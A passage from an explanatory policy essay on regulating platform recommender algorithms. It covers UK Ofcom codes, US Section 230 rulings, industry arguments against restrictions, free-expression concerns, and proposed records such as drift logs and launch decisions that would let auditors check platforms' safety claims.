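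The first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommend that higher-risk services which test recommender changes on live users also measure whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. Under separate codes, in force since July 2025, services that pose a medium or high risk to children should filter harmful content out of their feeds. *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement of 16 November by the minister for online safety, announces amendments laid before Parliament that also recommend removing illegal content from children's recommended feeds.

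The British rules have a large gap for lawful extremist content shown to adults. If the video that calls immigrants an occupying force is legal, a platform may have to keep it out of a 15-year-old's feed as hateful content, but it has no general duty to stop recommending it to a 30-year-old.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether this protection covers recommendations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over a dangerous challenge recommended to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from a lawsuit by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston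 church shooting, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer.

### The case against broad restrictions

In *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, a submission to an inquiry into radicalisation, Johnson and Kertai (2026) argue against banning or discouraging personalised recommendations. They work for ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology. They accept that recommenders raise legitimate concerns, but argue that broad restrictions would also remove much that is useful. They want governments to promote better user controls, responsible innovation, transparency and independent research.

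Some evidence from live platforms supports them. YouTube recommended more moderate videos than heavy viewers of far-right content chose for themselves, so a law that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones could increase extremist viewing among people who already follow extremist channels. The same law might have the opposite effect on Twitter, where the ranked feed showed angrier posts than the chronological one.

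The argument is weaker against rules about what a personalised feed optimises for. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would still allow personalisation but would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. ITIF's alternatives leave the main decision with the company, and disclosing that a demotion has been lifted doesn't reinstate it.

Legal duties can also threaten free expression. A platform that risks a large fine for recommending too much hateful content, but no penalty for suppressing a documentary about such content, will tend to suppress both. The EU's law partly addresses this by listing freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must consider, but creators may never learn that a platform demoted their work.

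Governments may also gain informal influence over moderation. A member of TikTok's safety staff showed the BBC internal records in which a complaint that a politician had been compared to a chicken had higher priority than a 17-year-old's report of cyberbullying. He believed TikTok set such priorities to keep good relations with politicians and avoid regulation or bans. TikTok said the claim misrepresented its system and that dedicated teams handle child-safety cases separately.

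### Records that would let outsiders check

At the March 2026 hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Meta, TikTok, X and Google whether their services had more misinformation than a year earlier. None of them gave a figure. TikTok's representative said that, of the violating content the company removed in the third quarter of 2025, it had found 99.3% without a user report and had removed about 90% of that before anyone viewed it. These percentages don't account for violating content that TikTok failed to find.

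The companies also described what outsiders can inspect. About 1,000 researchers worldwide use TikTok's research interface, X publishes code, and Meta has published 22 descriptions of how its AI systems work. This access helps outsiders study posts and designs, but they also need records of what users were shown and what managers knew when they approved a change.

X now has to report on how it deals with suspected hate and terror content that users flag. It sent its first quarterly report in October 2026, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). These reports can help Ofcom check how X responds to complaints, but not how often X recommends hateful posts to people who never complain.

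The records below would allow a more direct check.

| Record | What it should contain | Company claim it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A separate rating for each harm, with exposure before and after each safeguard | "Our safeguards work" |
| Drift log | Every alarm, the measurements behind it, the cause, and the dates of discovery and repair | "We fix problems quickly" |
| Launch decision | Effects on engagement and on the most exposed users, any objections, and who approved the launch | "We don't trade safety for growth" |
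| Labelling record | Each version of the rules, and old samples relabelled under the new ones | "Prevalence hasn't changed" |

Suppose a launch record shows that a new ranker raised watch time by 0.8% and the harmful share for the most exposed users from 2% to 2.4%. A manager approved it over the safety team's objection and promised to review it after 60 days. An auditor could check the drift log for that review and, if the share had reached 3%, ask why the ranker was still running. Without the launch record, the company could plausibly claim nobody expected the rise.

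A company could still leave out awkward entries or rewrite them later. To prevent this, it could deposit each month's records with an independent auditor and let the auditor compare a random sample of releases with the raw logs. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to undergo yearly independent audits and to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. Publishing every threshold immediately would help people evade the rules, so the company could give regulators and auditors the full records first and release a public version several months later.
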